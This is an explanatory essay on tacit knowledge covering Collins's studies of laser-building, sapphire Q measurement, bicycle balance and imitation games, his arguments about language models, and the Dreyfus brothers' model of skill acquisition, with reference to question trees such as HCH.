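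## Collins's relational and somatic kinds of tacit knowledge

In 1970, as a master's student in sociology at the University of Essex, Harry Collins began studying what experts fail to pass on in writing. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he was looking for a thesis topic, wandered around the university's laboratories and ended up writing about physicists trying to copy a new type of laser. He had never heard of Polanyi, and he recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that a referee for his first paper told him he was writing about tacit knowledge.

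*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by what stops people from making it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but have not said, because they are keeping it secret, have overlooked it or do not know what the other person lacks. Somatic tacit knowledge is skill in the body and brain. Science might describe it, but people cannot acquire it by reading the description. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it only by taking part in that community. Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but he sees no way yet to do this for collective knowledge.

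### Starting from the explicit

The dictionary defines "tacit" as unspoken, but Polanyi used it for what people cannot say. Collins thinks that confusing what is not said with what cannot be said muddles the whole discussion. He argues that we need to know what "explicit" means before we can say why someone can't make something explicit. He also thinks earlier writers were puzzled by the wrong thing. To him, "what is strange is that anything can be told," since cats hunt without telling anyone how, and people have always done most things the same way.

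He therefore begins with what he calls strings, which are "bits of stuff inscribed with patterns". A printed page is a string, and so are sound waves in the air and the marks that waves leave on a beach. Collins avoids the word "sign" because it already implies a meaning, and he wants to explain how people get meaning across without assuming it at the start. A string can affect things in four ways:

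- It can hit them. People once treated a swelling on a tendon by smashing the family Bible down on it.
- It can leave a copy of its pattern on them.
- It can work mechanically, as code does in a computer, or as a sergeant's shout does on trained soldiers, who come to attention without thinking.
- A person can interpret it, as new recruits do with the same shout. If the sergeant tells recruits that today the shout means "relax", they can probably manage it, but trained soldiers would find it very hard.

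Collins also distinguishes four senses of "explicable", which Thornton (2013) lists in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. Elaboration means saying more, so that a longer text works where a shorter one failed. Transformation means putting a string into a form that has an effect the original lacked, for example by decoding an encrypted message. Mechanization means building a machine that does what the person does, and explanation means giving a scientific account of how it happens. Collins admits that he has no theory of why there should be four senses.

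A tree of written questions relies mostly on elaboration. Engineers may mechanize a task, or scientists may explain it, without writing anything that helps a reader do it. So when Collins calls some knowledge explicable in principle, he does not always mean that a limited-context worker could use the result.

### Copying a laser

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser produces powerful pulses from carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 but kept it secret until early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed members of all seven and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

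The laser was neither large nor very expensive, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, even unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or an exchange of staff. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

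Scientists withheld some knowledge deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done it, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists also kept secrets face to face by answering a visitor's questions but volunteering nothing. One said that he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Answering this way let them seem open while holding back anything the visitor did not know to ask about.

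Other omissions were innocent. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossibly difficult, but another British group filed the shape roughly from templates and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One sentence saying that the shape needn't be exact would have prevented the misunderstanding, which Collins estimated had wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

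Nobody could have written a similar sentence about the transformer. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory saw that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer (roughly, how strongly it resists a change in current). He noticed this only because of his previous experience, since laser builders then thought inductance hardly mattered.

The study is good evidence that this literature was not enough, but weaker evidence about writing in general, because the early articles were mostly claims to have got there first. No one tried to get the missing details through persistent correspondence, and some of the successful contacts were phone calls, which carry only sound. By 1974 a far more detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory was following it, though its members had first phoned the authors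 to check the tolerances. Collins did not yet know whether they would succeed. TEA lasers were also unreliable. One scientist reckoned that the big ones worked about one day in five, so a copy could fail even if its builders knew as much as anyone.

### Measuring how long sapphire rings

A sapphire crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its ringing dies away after it is struck. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, and for about 20 years a group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside that group had measured more than about 50 million, although groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed the Glasgow group's attempts.

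To measure Q, the physicists hung a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating with an electric field and tracked the decay with a laser. Energy could leak into the thread, its clamp or the remaining air, and any leak made the Q look lower than it was, so mistakes tended to produce low readings.

In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow group tried hanging it in 20 different ways but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed him because they had seen how carefully he worked. He returned in 1999 with another crystal, and after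 90 hours in the laboratory over one week, they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Much of what the visits conveyed was ordinary practical detail, and some of it was already in print.

| Detail | What writing had conveyed | What working together conveyed | A question that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
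| Length of the thread | A diagram in the Russians' book, which readers could easily take as not to scale | Keep it as short as possible, so that it is less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal | Is the thread really as short as you have drawn it? |
| Vacuum | Probably nothing, since reports rarely describe trial runs | A poorer vacuum is good enough for trial runs and halves the pumping time | How long do you pump before an ordinary run? |
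| Clamp | How it works and that it matters | Tiny repeated adjustments are worth making | How many times do you readjust it before you give up? |
| Grease on the thread | A fatty film, such as pork fat, is important | What the right amount looks like | How can I tell when there is enough? |
| Patience | Nothing about how long to persist | The same low reading all morning may still be wrong | How long do you go on before you believe a result? |

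Checkhov could have answered most of these questions in a short letter, but to ask them, the Glasgow group would have needed to doubt choices that seemed sensible. For example, they used long threads because the finished detectors would have long ones, and they had no obvious reason to think this was a problem.

The grease was harder to describe. Checkhov sometimes greased a thick thread with lard, wiped it and hung the crystal in it. This left a thin track of grease for the fine silk thread that replaced it. He also greased the silk by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method but found that some people's skin was too dry, and their notebook records a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease". One experimenter judged the band of grease by eye and said there was "a feel for what's enough". Photographs of good and bad bands might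 have conveyed part of that, much as the British police's slides did for faces. Collins doubts that photographs can replace a demonstration, but his study did not test this.

The patience an experiment requires can partly be expressed in numbers. Collins suggests that scientists report how difficult an experiment was as well as how they did it. In his invented example, a team needed 165 runs over 17 months for its first success and now needs about seven runs for each new sample. A reader in Glasgow who had figures like these would not have taken one morning's low readings as final.

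The reader would also have had to believe it. The head of the Glasgow group came to trust Checkhov by working beside him and seeing his predictions come true, and that trust kept the group going through months of failure. Someone who gets a low reading while following written answers can't tell whether they have made a mistake or the original claim was false. It was probably possible to succeed without personal contact, though. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had reproduced the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire.

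### What the questioner has to suspect

The sapphire paper names four causes that fit what Collins later called relational knowledge, and each makes different demands on a questioner.

When an expert is keeping something secret, the questioner must suspect that something is missing and find a question the expert cannot evade without lying. The laser builders would not lie, so a precise question could get an answer that a general one did not. But an expert does not have to reply, and a competitor may stop answering.

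Collins calls it "mismatched salience" when the expert and the learner pay attention to different things, so that the expert does not realise what needs saying and the learner does not know what to ask. A learner who suspects nothing in particular can still get round this by describing their whole set-up and asking what looks odd. Given such a description, Checkhov would probably have noticed the long threads. Limited-context workers would struggle to do this because each sees only a small part of the set-up.

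Collins calls knowledge "ostensive" when people convey it by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel it. In a written exchange, the questioner has to realise that a word such as "enough" is too vague and ask for a measurement or a comparison. This works only if someone has found a suitable measure.

Finally, experts may do something that matters without knowing that it matters, so asking them for their reasons is useless. The questioner has to guess which feature matters, or ask for a complete description of a working device and compare it with one that doesn't work. Thornton quotes a later article in which Collins says that early laser builders copied a short electrical lead from existing designs without knowing that its length was important. Thornton asks how this can be tacit knowledge if nobody knew it. He is right that nobody knew why the lead had to be short, but a colleague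 could still have measured it and reported its length in a letter.

This last cause also fits badly under the name "relational". Léna Soler, Sjoerd Zwart and Régis Catinaud edited a journal issue on the book, and their summary in Philosophia Scientiæ's *Appel à contributions/ Call for Papers* defines the relational kind as knowledge that people could make explicit but have not, for contingent reasons to do with the relation between them. Collins likewise says he chose the name because whether such knowledge is tacit depends on the relation between the parties. But better relations would not have revealed the importance of inductance while neither party suspected it. In all four causes, it seems that neither the human body nor the nature of society prevents anyone from putting the knowledge into words. Collins's first name for this kind, "contingent", describes that shared feature better.

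A secret formula in a company's safe is explicit to the company, so it can sensibly be called tacit only from the viewpoint of people who lack the key. Collins finds relational tacit knowledge less theoretically interesting than the collective kind, but Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, concentrates on it because it exposes how ambiguous the line between tacit and explicit is. He argues that this ambiguity has practical uses, including in labour conflicts. For example, when employees "work to rule", they do only what the manual requires, and managers see from the resulting delays how much the manual leaves out.

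Some evidence suggests that relational knowledge is common outside physics. Henry and his colleagues filmed routine visits to doctors, then showed the recordings to the doctors and patients and asked what they had been thinking. When Henry applied Collins's classification to their comments, most of them concerned things that people had merely failed to notice during the visit. A method that collects comments will find knowledge that people can put into words, so the result reveals little about how much knowledge they couldn't express. But the recordings prompted people to mention things that an interviewer might not have thought to ask about.

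### The formula for riding a bicycle

Somatic knowledge raises a different difficulty, since a complete and correct statement of it may be useless to the reader. Polanyi said he knew how to ride a bicycle but could not tell how he kept his balance. He still gave a rule for it in "The Logic of Tacit Inference": a rider who starts to fall to one side must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of lean.

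The rule follows from elementary mechanics. Suppose a bicycle and rider of total mass m travel at speed v around a circle of radius r, leaning at an angle θ from the vertical. Their centre of mass is a distance h from the point where the tyres touch the road, measured along the lean.

1. Moving in a circle takes a sideways force of mv²/r, which comes from friction between the tyres and the road.
2. The road also pushes upward with a force equal to the weight, mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.
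3. The upward push tends to tip the bicycle further over. Its turning effect about the centre of mass is mg × h sin θ.
4. The friction tends to bring the bicycle upright, with a turning effect of (mv²/r) × h cos θ.
5. The lean stays constant when the two effects are equal. The mass and the height cancel out, leaving

r = v² / (g · tan θ)

For small leans, tan θ is almost proportional to the angle, so this agrees with Polanyi's version.

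For a rider leaning 5 degrees at 3 metres per second, about 11 kilometres an hour, the radius of the turn is 9 / (9.81 × 0.0875), or about 10.5 metres. At 6 metres per second it is about 42 metres, because doubling the speed quadruples the radius. If the bicycle's wheels are a metre apart, the rider must turn the front wheel by roughly 5.5 degrees at the lower speed and 1.4 degrees at the higher one.

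A beginner cannot ride by doing this calculation. If we treat the rider as a weight one metre above the road, a 5-degree lean grows to 10 degrees in about 0.4 seconds unless the rider steers. In that time the rider would have to measure the lean and speed, calculate the radius and turn the handlebars by the right amount, then start again because the lean had changed. The formula also gives only the curve that keeps the lean constant. To come upright, the rider must briefly turn more sharply than that, and the formula does not specify for how long. The sentence "steer towards the side you are falling" may give a beginner some help, but they must learn by practice how far and how fast to steer.

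Collins calls this "somatic-limit" knowledge, which people can write out in principle but cannot use because of the limits of their bodies. He argues that these limits are ours rather than part of cycling itself, since a creature with a much faster brain could ride by the formula. A robot with faster reactions might also manage it, and robots that ride bicycles already existed when the editors of Philosophia Scientiæ planned their issue on his book. Collins also imagines a cyclist on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's. The lean in the example would take about a second to double there, so a quick thinker would have a better chance of riding by the formula.

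Collins distinguishes this from "somatic-affordance" knowledge, which people can use only because of what their bodies are made of, so machines made of other materials generally can't use it. Checkhov's use of grease from his nose may be a small example, although lard also worked.

A cyclist could not have supplied the formula, however many questions they were asked. Someone who already suspected that steering matters could ask, "Which way do you turn the handlebars when you start to fall to the left?", and the cyclist could go out and check. But the relation between speed, lean and radius had to come from someone who knew mechanics. Henry's example of a patient with a rash is similar. If the rash depends on the level of an antibody in the blood, the patient can't feel that level change, so an interview won't reveal when it changed, but a machine that measures antibodies could.

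A tree of clerks could use the written formula to calculate, from a record of a ride, whether the rider was balanced in each bend, but they could not do it fast enough to keep a bicycle upright. So the speed at which a task must be done matters as much as whether someone can describe it. Reading a chart or reviewing a contract does not have to be done in half a second, so the example of cycling may make skilled work seem less divisible than it often is. Collins complains that writers on tacit knowledge have relied too heavily on examples of bodily skill.

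### Whose knowledge the machine makes explicit

Thornton finds it strange that Collins, discussing the bicycle, says the possibility of a robot rider makes this part of cycling "not quite so tacit after all". A skilled typist knows where the keys are without looking, and an engineer who builds a typing machine in another city does not change how the typist knows it. Thornton calls such an effect "action at a distance" and concludes that Collins is describing tasks, not anyone's knowledge of them. He traces the mistake to Collins's use of "strings", which covers almost anything with a pattern, so that almost any mechanical process counts as making something explicit.

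Thornton is right about the typist and about the cyclist, who can explain no more after engineers build the robot than before. Turner, in his *Introduction* to a collection on tacit knowledge, draws a related lesson from Collins's examples, that a machine can replace a person at a task without working in a similar way. But someone who only needs the typing done, like Hawley's client who wants the drains fixed, has good reason to ask about the task rather than the person. Much of the disagreement goes away if people who call a skill "explicable" say for whom and in which of the four senses.

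Collins wrote his own defence before Thornton's paper, in response to Henry and Lowney. Henry had objected that whether knowledge is tacit depends on how it functions for the people who rely on it. Collins answered that he was interested in knowledge as something that passes between people, but conceded that his view was "not quite squared-away", since he also holds that only humans know anything. Lowney, in *Ineffable, Tacit, Explicable and Explicit* (2011), accepted that a mechanical model is one way to make knowledge explicit, but proposed a broader continuum that includes knowledge people can explain only indirectly or in part.

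Lowney also offered a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge. Collins replied that no craft belongs to a single kind, because all three usually occur together. Engineers can mechanize much of a master baker's work, for example, but Collins thinks judging whether the loaf is acceptable takes collective knowledge. He adds that the three kinds feel the same to a learner, who in each case finds that they need to spend time with someone who knows. This makes it hard to decide when to stop asking. If the baker's answers don't help, a questioner cannot easily tell whether the baker is hiding something, has overlooked it or could not put it into words.

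## Collective tacit knowledge and fluency in an expert community's language

Crossing a busy junction by bicycle depends on social conventions that the formula for balancing does not cover. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge* quotes a passage from Collins's 2010 book in which he points out that cyclists have to make eye contact with drivers in just the way that gets them across safely. The conventions differ between Amsterdam, London and Delhi, and in China people ride at night without lights, which would look suicidal in the West. This is collective knowledge in Collins's sense, and he calls the way people acquire it socialization.

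### The argument from traffic

Collins's argument starts with the claim that riding a bicycle in traffic differs in kind from balancing on one. A creature with a faster brain could balance by following a formula, but speed alone would not enable it to know what the drivers around it expect. Collins makes the same point about Data, an android in "Star Trek" who sees a dance once and repeats the steps perfectly. Data then improvises just as well, which he thinks is the scriptwriters' mistake, because whether a new step counts as an improvisation or looks foolish depends on changing fashions, the partner and the place.

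The difference may be one of quantity, though. Much of what a visiting cyclist lacks looks like relational knowledge, since a resident could tell them that drivers here never stop at crossings. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary traffic in cities such as San Francisco and Phoenix, so engineers can evidently build some of these customs into a machine. Collins argued that a machine taken abroad would not adapt as a human driver does. The taxis do not show whether he was right, because companies test them in each new city before opening a service.

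Collins also argues that conventions keep changing and that no individual controls them. Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* quotes a summary in which his example is language, which speakers change collectively and each speaker can only "borrow". But railway timetables also change, and they are fully explicit. When conventions change, someone has to update the description, which is a serious obstacle only if they change faster than people can describe them.

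Collins next argues that no list of rules can anticipate every new context, relying on Wittgenstein's point that any finite set of instructions can be followed in more than one way. But if that makes traffic customs impossible to state, it also makes the rule "add two" impossible to state. People also don't need a complete list in advance if they can describe the junction in front of them and ask what to do. However, a newcomer may not know which details to describe, and may leave out that the driver has slowed slightly, which a local would take as an invitation to cross.

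Collins concludes that the knowledge belongs to the community, but Stephen Turner doubts that any such shared thing exists. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), Turner argues that no plausible mechanism could pass a tacit practice from one person to another. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he adds that Collins confuses "collective" with "social". Collins's evidence shows people interacting, and in Turner's view an account of their interactions explains their understanding without anything collective. Gulick objects in *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice* (1998) that Turner's explanation rests entirely on individual habits. Collins compares the social to Newton's gravity, which nobody could see or touch but which had evident consequences. He uses the social to explain other things and does not claim to explain the social itself.

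Turner seems right that similar behaviour does not prove that people have the same thing inside them. If he is right, this knowledge consists of many people's separate habits, so there is less reason to think it is beyond description in principle. But a newcomer to Delhi would still have to form habits that fit everyone else's, and Turner's argument does not show that reading could produce them.

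### Learning to talk physics

Collins's own fieldwork suggests that a person can learn a great deal from a community without sharing its practices. From the mid-1990s he spent about a decade among physicists building detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space produced by events such as the merger of two black holes. He went to nearly all their conferences and talked physics over coffee and dinner. He could not do a calculation or help build the apparatus, but he found he could take part competently in technical conversation. He called this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a specialist field without the ability to practise in that field.

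The idea also came from a dispute about whether computers need bodies to be intelligent. Collins imagined raising a talking lion cub among people. Lions' knees don't bend as ours do, so a society of lions would have no word for chairs like ours, but the cub could learn to recognise and discuss them. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) concludes that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, though one individual can learn it without such a body. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) makes the bolder claim that someone who has only talked with practitioners can, in principle, become so fluent that no test of language alone could distinguish them from a practitioner.

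An argument from 2000 shows how much this fluency involves. Barry Barish directed LIGO, an American project to build detectors four kilometres long. Collins suggested to him that the project needed more research on noise in its 40-metre prototype. Barish replied that the prototype was already nearly quiet enough and that a hundredfold increase in length would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which gets more light into the instrument and which the large detectors would need. It had not. He then asked whether changing the configuration could introduce new noise. Barish agreed that it could, but he thought dealing with such noise would take hard work and was not a fundamental problem.

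A worker who saw only Barish's claim about length would probably have accepted it. Collins could ask a useful question because he already knew that the large detectors would run differently.

### The imitation games

Collins and his colleagues test interactional expertise with the imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machines. A judge sends written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the judge's own group and one who is pretending to. Judges make up their own questions, typically six to eight, according to *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021). In one game about sight, the judge asked whether a person could tell a tennis ball that touched the line from one that landed a millimetre away.

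Collins and his colleagues ran each comparison in both directions. Blind people tried to convince sighted judges that they could see, and sighted people tried to convince blind judges that they were blind. The researchers expected the blind pretenders to do better, because blind people spend their lives among people who talk about seeing, while few sighted people spend much time among the blind. They ran similar games on colour blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison.

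They scored the judges with an identification ratio, which is the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of answers, including "don't know". A ratio of 0 means the judges did no better than chance, and 1 means they were always right. Slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences give these results.

| Minority group | Ratio when they pretended to belong to the majority | Ratio when the majority pretended to belong to them |
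|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind people | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| People with perfect pitch | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Blind people | 0.13 | 0.86 |

If no judge answered "don't know", a ratio of 0.86 would mean that judges were right 93% of the time, and a ratio of 0.05 would mean they were right about 53% of the time. Colour-blind people could therefore talk about colour almost as if they saw it, but people without perfect pitch usually failed to pass as having it.

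The pattern fits the idea that people learn from the talk around them, but differences between the judges may explain some of it. Blind judges may ask more revealing questions because they know what sighted people, who rarely have to think about seeing, tend to overlook. Arsal's team also note that some participants played several roles, although the original analysis treated their results as independent. In the team's version, every participant described crossing a street, once truthfully and once as a member of the other group, and judges assessed the transcripts one at a time. This removed differences between judges' questions, and the team still found evidence that people acquire the relevant tacit knowledge through immersion.

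The best-known game tested Collins himself. A gravitational-wave physicist sent seven questions to Collins and to a second physicist in the field. One asked whether a radio wave could affect a detector with electrically charged mirrors in the same way as a gravitational wave. Nine other physicists in the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Collins (2016) reports in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* that seven could not tell which set was his and two picked him as the physicist.

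The organisers banned mathematical questions and edited out signs of personal style. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* objects that a mathematical problem would surely have exposed the sociologist. Collins and Evans defended the ban by comparing mathematics to experiments, which physicists also do not do while talking. That defence is reasonable if the test is of conversation, but much of a physicist's judgment depends on calculation. One man's answers to seven questions also cover only a small part of a field.

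In 2015 Collins took a longer test with eight new questions. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers out of 32 without knowing who had written them. Three physicists from the field averaged 27 and Collins scored 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew his work averaged 17. One of the astronomers had relied on seminars, papers read for committees and popular science articles, so some exposure to the subject was not enough to answer like a specialist.

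Two social scientists without that background also marked the answers, and they gave every group between 17 and 20. This suggests that outsiders may not be able to check expert answers just by reading them.

### Workers who forget

These games give evidence both for and against using a tree of written questions. Experts could recognise fluency in their field from short written answers. But Collins needed nearly a decade of conversation to acquire that fluency, and blind people had been listening to sighted people all their lives. A worker who forgets everything between questions can't build up fluency gradually, so they must already have it when they receive a question, as the copies in HCH would if Hugh were a gravitational-wave physicist.

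A fluent worker can still be out of date. In 2015, Collins and a group of physicists answered a question about what noise a detector avoids by being underground. Collins emphasised changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air. By then, physicists had decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more, so when he marked their answers he thought they were all wrong. He believed that a short conversation could repair such technical gaps. A few written sentences might do the same for a worker in a tree, if someone noticed the need.

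He found it harder to replace his knowledge of the people. In September 2015, when the detectors picked up what proved to be the first gravitational wave, he saved 104 emails from two days of discussion. They came from 45 people. He roughly knew 20 of them, whereas a few years earlier he would have known about 40. He understood the words, but often could not judge how seriously to take a remark because he did not know who was making it or why.

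### Collins on language models

In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins argued that no computer would become fluent in a natural language or pass a demanding Turing test unless it was fully embedded in human society. He did not expect gradual improvements to existing techniques to produce a computer embedded in this way. He was wrong about fluency, since language models now converse and write fluently in many languages without having been part of any community.

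In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that language models come much closer to human socialization than earlier programs, which followed rules written by programmers. But he argues that learning from the internet is not socialization. Children learn to speak and to tell truth from falsehood in small groups of people they trust. Language models start with writing that mixes sound science with conspiracy theories, and human trainers have to correct them afterwards. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his, but one did not seem to exist and two were altered titles of books by other people. A follow-up, *More problems of large language models* (2026), classifies 13 kinds of failure and attributes them mainly to the models' sources of information.

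Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply the argument to new science, which they say develops mostly through talk in closed groups of experts before anyone writes much down. They argue that models appear to get cleverer largely because people have written more for them to learn from. To test this, they altered the Monty Hall problem. In the original, one box holds a car and two hold goats. A contestant picks a box, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant doubles their chance of winning the car by switching. In April 2025 they asked 20 models whether survivors of an apocalypse playing this game should switch, and every model's answer was yes. Ten people answered the same question, and all ten considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car.

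The contrast is striking but less clean than 20 to 10. Fourteen people replied, and Collins and Thorne excluded four, two for giving no reason and two for disputing the original solution. Two of the remaining ten wrongly put the odds at 50:50. The question also omits which prize the contestant wants. Collins and Thorne expect models to pass once people have discussed the puzzle in print. Their theory therefore fits both failure now and success later, so only unpublished puzzles can test it.

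Collins and Thorne also write that language models fail on new kinds of questions that people have not discussed in writing. That claim is no longer tenable, since AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics whose solutions nobody had written down. Collins and Thorne allow that machines could contribute to "hypernormal" science, where researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematical proof may fit that description, because a computer can check each step, but deciding which odd new paper deserves a physicist's time does not. Physicists told Collins that they ignored one such paper partly because they had never heard of its author or journal. He and Thorne did not report how a language model would have judged it.

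Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which concerns the internal structure that causes a system's behaviour. A model could have this kind of tacit knowledge without belonging to any community.

### Reading a community's texts and taking part in it

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes large models as a way for people to access and reorganize what others have created. A reader of a community's texts can see what its members chose to record, often after they had stopped arguing about it. Someone who takes part in the community can also ask its members questions, be corrected by them, learn whom they trust and persuade them to change their minds.

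The short electrical lead in the early TEA lasers illustrates the delay, because groups were using it before written explanations appeared. Collins and Thorne explain that groups with a working laser kept the lead short by mounting the heavy capacitor upside down above the top electrode, whereas people working from circuit diagrams naturally put it on the bench.

Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as a continuation of conversation once people know one another face to face. People can take part in a community by letter, but they have to remember earlier exchanges, which a worker who starts afresh with every question cannot do.

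A language model used as such a worker starts with whatever it learned in training. It would probably do well on questions like those Collins answered in 2015, most of which textbooks and review articles cover. It would be less reliable on a dispute that physicists were still having in private. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model learning from a group's spoken discussions, though they think it would also need a grounding in physics as a whole, which Collins lacked. A model trained on both could use that knowledge to answer every question, even though it kept no memory of earlier ones.

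## Dreyfus's model of how novices become experts

People who join a community of experts still have to practise, often for years, to become experts themselves. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued that during those years people gradually stop using the rules they started with. If the brothers are right, an expert asked for the rules behind a judgment may have none to write down.

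Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus first described their model in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), a report for the US Air Force. They relied on interviews with pilots, an ethnographer's account of learning to improvise jazz, and a psychologist's work on how chess players see the board. Their five stages were novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they changed these to novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. The model covers adults who start with an instructor or a manual, not children who learn by imitation.

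### A driver at each stage

Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, describes someone learning to drive a car with a manual gearbox. A novice follows rules about things that anyone can recognise without having driven, such as the speedometer reading. One rule is to shift into second gear at 10 miles an hour, which often works badly because a car that is heavily loaded or climbing a hill stalls if the driver shifts up too soon.

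An advanced beginner has driven enough to recognise the sound of an engine racing or straining. No description can replace hearing a few examples. The driver can then use maxims in Polanyi's sense, such as changing up when the engine sounds like it is racing, but still decides by following instructions.

With more experience, the driver notices more than they can handle. A competent driver copes by choosing a goal, which determines what to attend to and what to ignore. On a curved motorway exit, they watch their speed and ignore the gears. They consider the road surface and how rushed they are, decide they are going too fast, and choose whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. Rules help with parts of this, but no set of rules covers every choice of goal, because situations differ in more ways than anyone can list. The driver therefore feels responsible for the result, and is relieved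 or shaken by it. Dreyfus thinks people who avoid this involvement never get past competence. If so, workers who never learn how their answers turned out could not get past it either.

A proficient driver approaching a bend in the rain feels immediately that they are going too fast. They don't have to choose a goal or weigh up what matters, but they still use rules to decide what to do. An expert takes their foot off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount without having to decide. Experts have learned to tell apart situations that look alike to a proficient driver but need different responses, and in familiar situations they don't use rules.

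### No compiled rules

In the 1980s many computer scientists built expert systems, programs that applied rules obtained by interviewing specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading advocate of these systems, thought that practice "compiles" knowledge. For example, we once had to think about each step of tying our shoes, but we now do them without thinking. On this view the rules are still in the expert's mind, and a patient interviewer might recover them.

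In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that experts respond to a whole situation as their experience of many similar ones has trained them to, and that they apply no rules, not even the beginner's rules quickly and unconsciously.

The Dreyfus brothers changed their minds about how past cases produce an expert's response. In 1986 they suggested that the brain might store many situations and find the one most like the present. Stuart Dreyfus explains in *System 0* (2014) that by 1988 they had learned that a neural network, a system of simple connected units, could map a situation directly to an action. Each experience slightly changes the strengths of the connections, and the network need not store it as a separate memory. This makes the questioner's task harder, because an expert might be able to recall and describe stored cases but cannot recall changes in connection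 strengths.

### The brothers' evidence

Much of their evidence is phenomenological, meaning it comes from careful descriptions of experience. Expert pilots told them that they no longer felt they were flying an aeroplane, only that they were flying. When pilots suddenly reflected on what they were doing, they felt that they were controlling a complicated machine, and they flew worse.

Such reports cannot show that unconscious rules are absent. In *Neuroscience and operations research* (2010), Stuart Dreyfus admits that in 1986 he and his brother could not convincingly refute the idea that experts follow unconscious rules. Trusting experts about what their work feels like is also in some tension with distrusting the rules they give for it. Dreyfus could reply that people can observe what stands out to them in a situation but can only guess at what made it stand out.

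The brothers also cited an experiment in which 24 people had to decide which of four envelopes to turn over to test the rule that a sealed letter has a fivepenny stamp. Twenty-two correctly chose the sealed envelope and the one with a fourpenny stamp. Only seven solved a problem with the same logical form but arbitrary symbols. This shows that familiar material helps people reason, but it doesn't show that experts reason without rules. It also suggests a risk in splitting a problem into subquestions, since removing the context may make a question harder even if nothing logically necessary is missing.

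Speed chess is their best-known example. Strong players can play well at five to ten seconds a move, which leaves little time to compare alternatives. The brothers had an international master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers read out at about one per second while playing five-second chess against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games.

Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, point out that the Dreyfus brothers did not report how much weaker Kaplan's opponent was or whether Kaplan played differently when he was not doing sums. In larger, controlled experiments, Robbins and colleagues found that people chose substantially worse chess moves when a second task occupied their conscious attention. The test positions demanded short, exact calculations, so purely strategic play might suffer less. However, Gobet and Chassy note that such calculations are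 crucial at some point in nearly every game between masters.

Other results support a large role for intuition. Gobet and Chassy cite a finding that performance at about 5 seconds a move shares 81% of its variance with ratings from games at about 180 seconds a move. This means the best players at slow chess are mostly the best at fast chess. But the ranking could stay the same even if everyone played worse at speed, and other studies show that players do play worse with less time to think. Grandmasters still play fairly well at speed, so they must recognise a great deal at a glance.

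### When experts are asked for their rules

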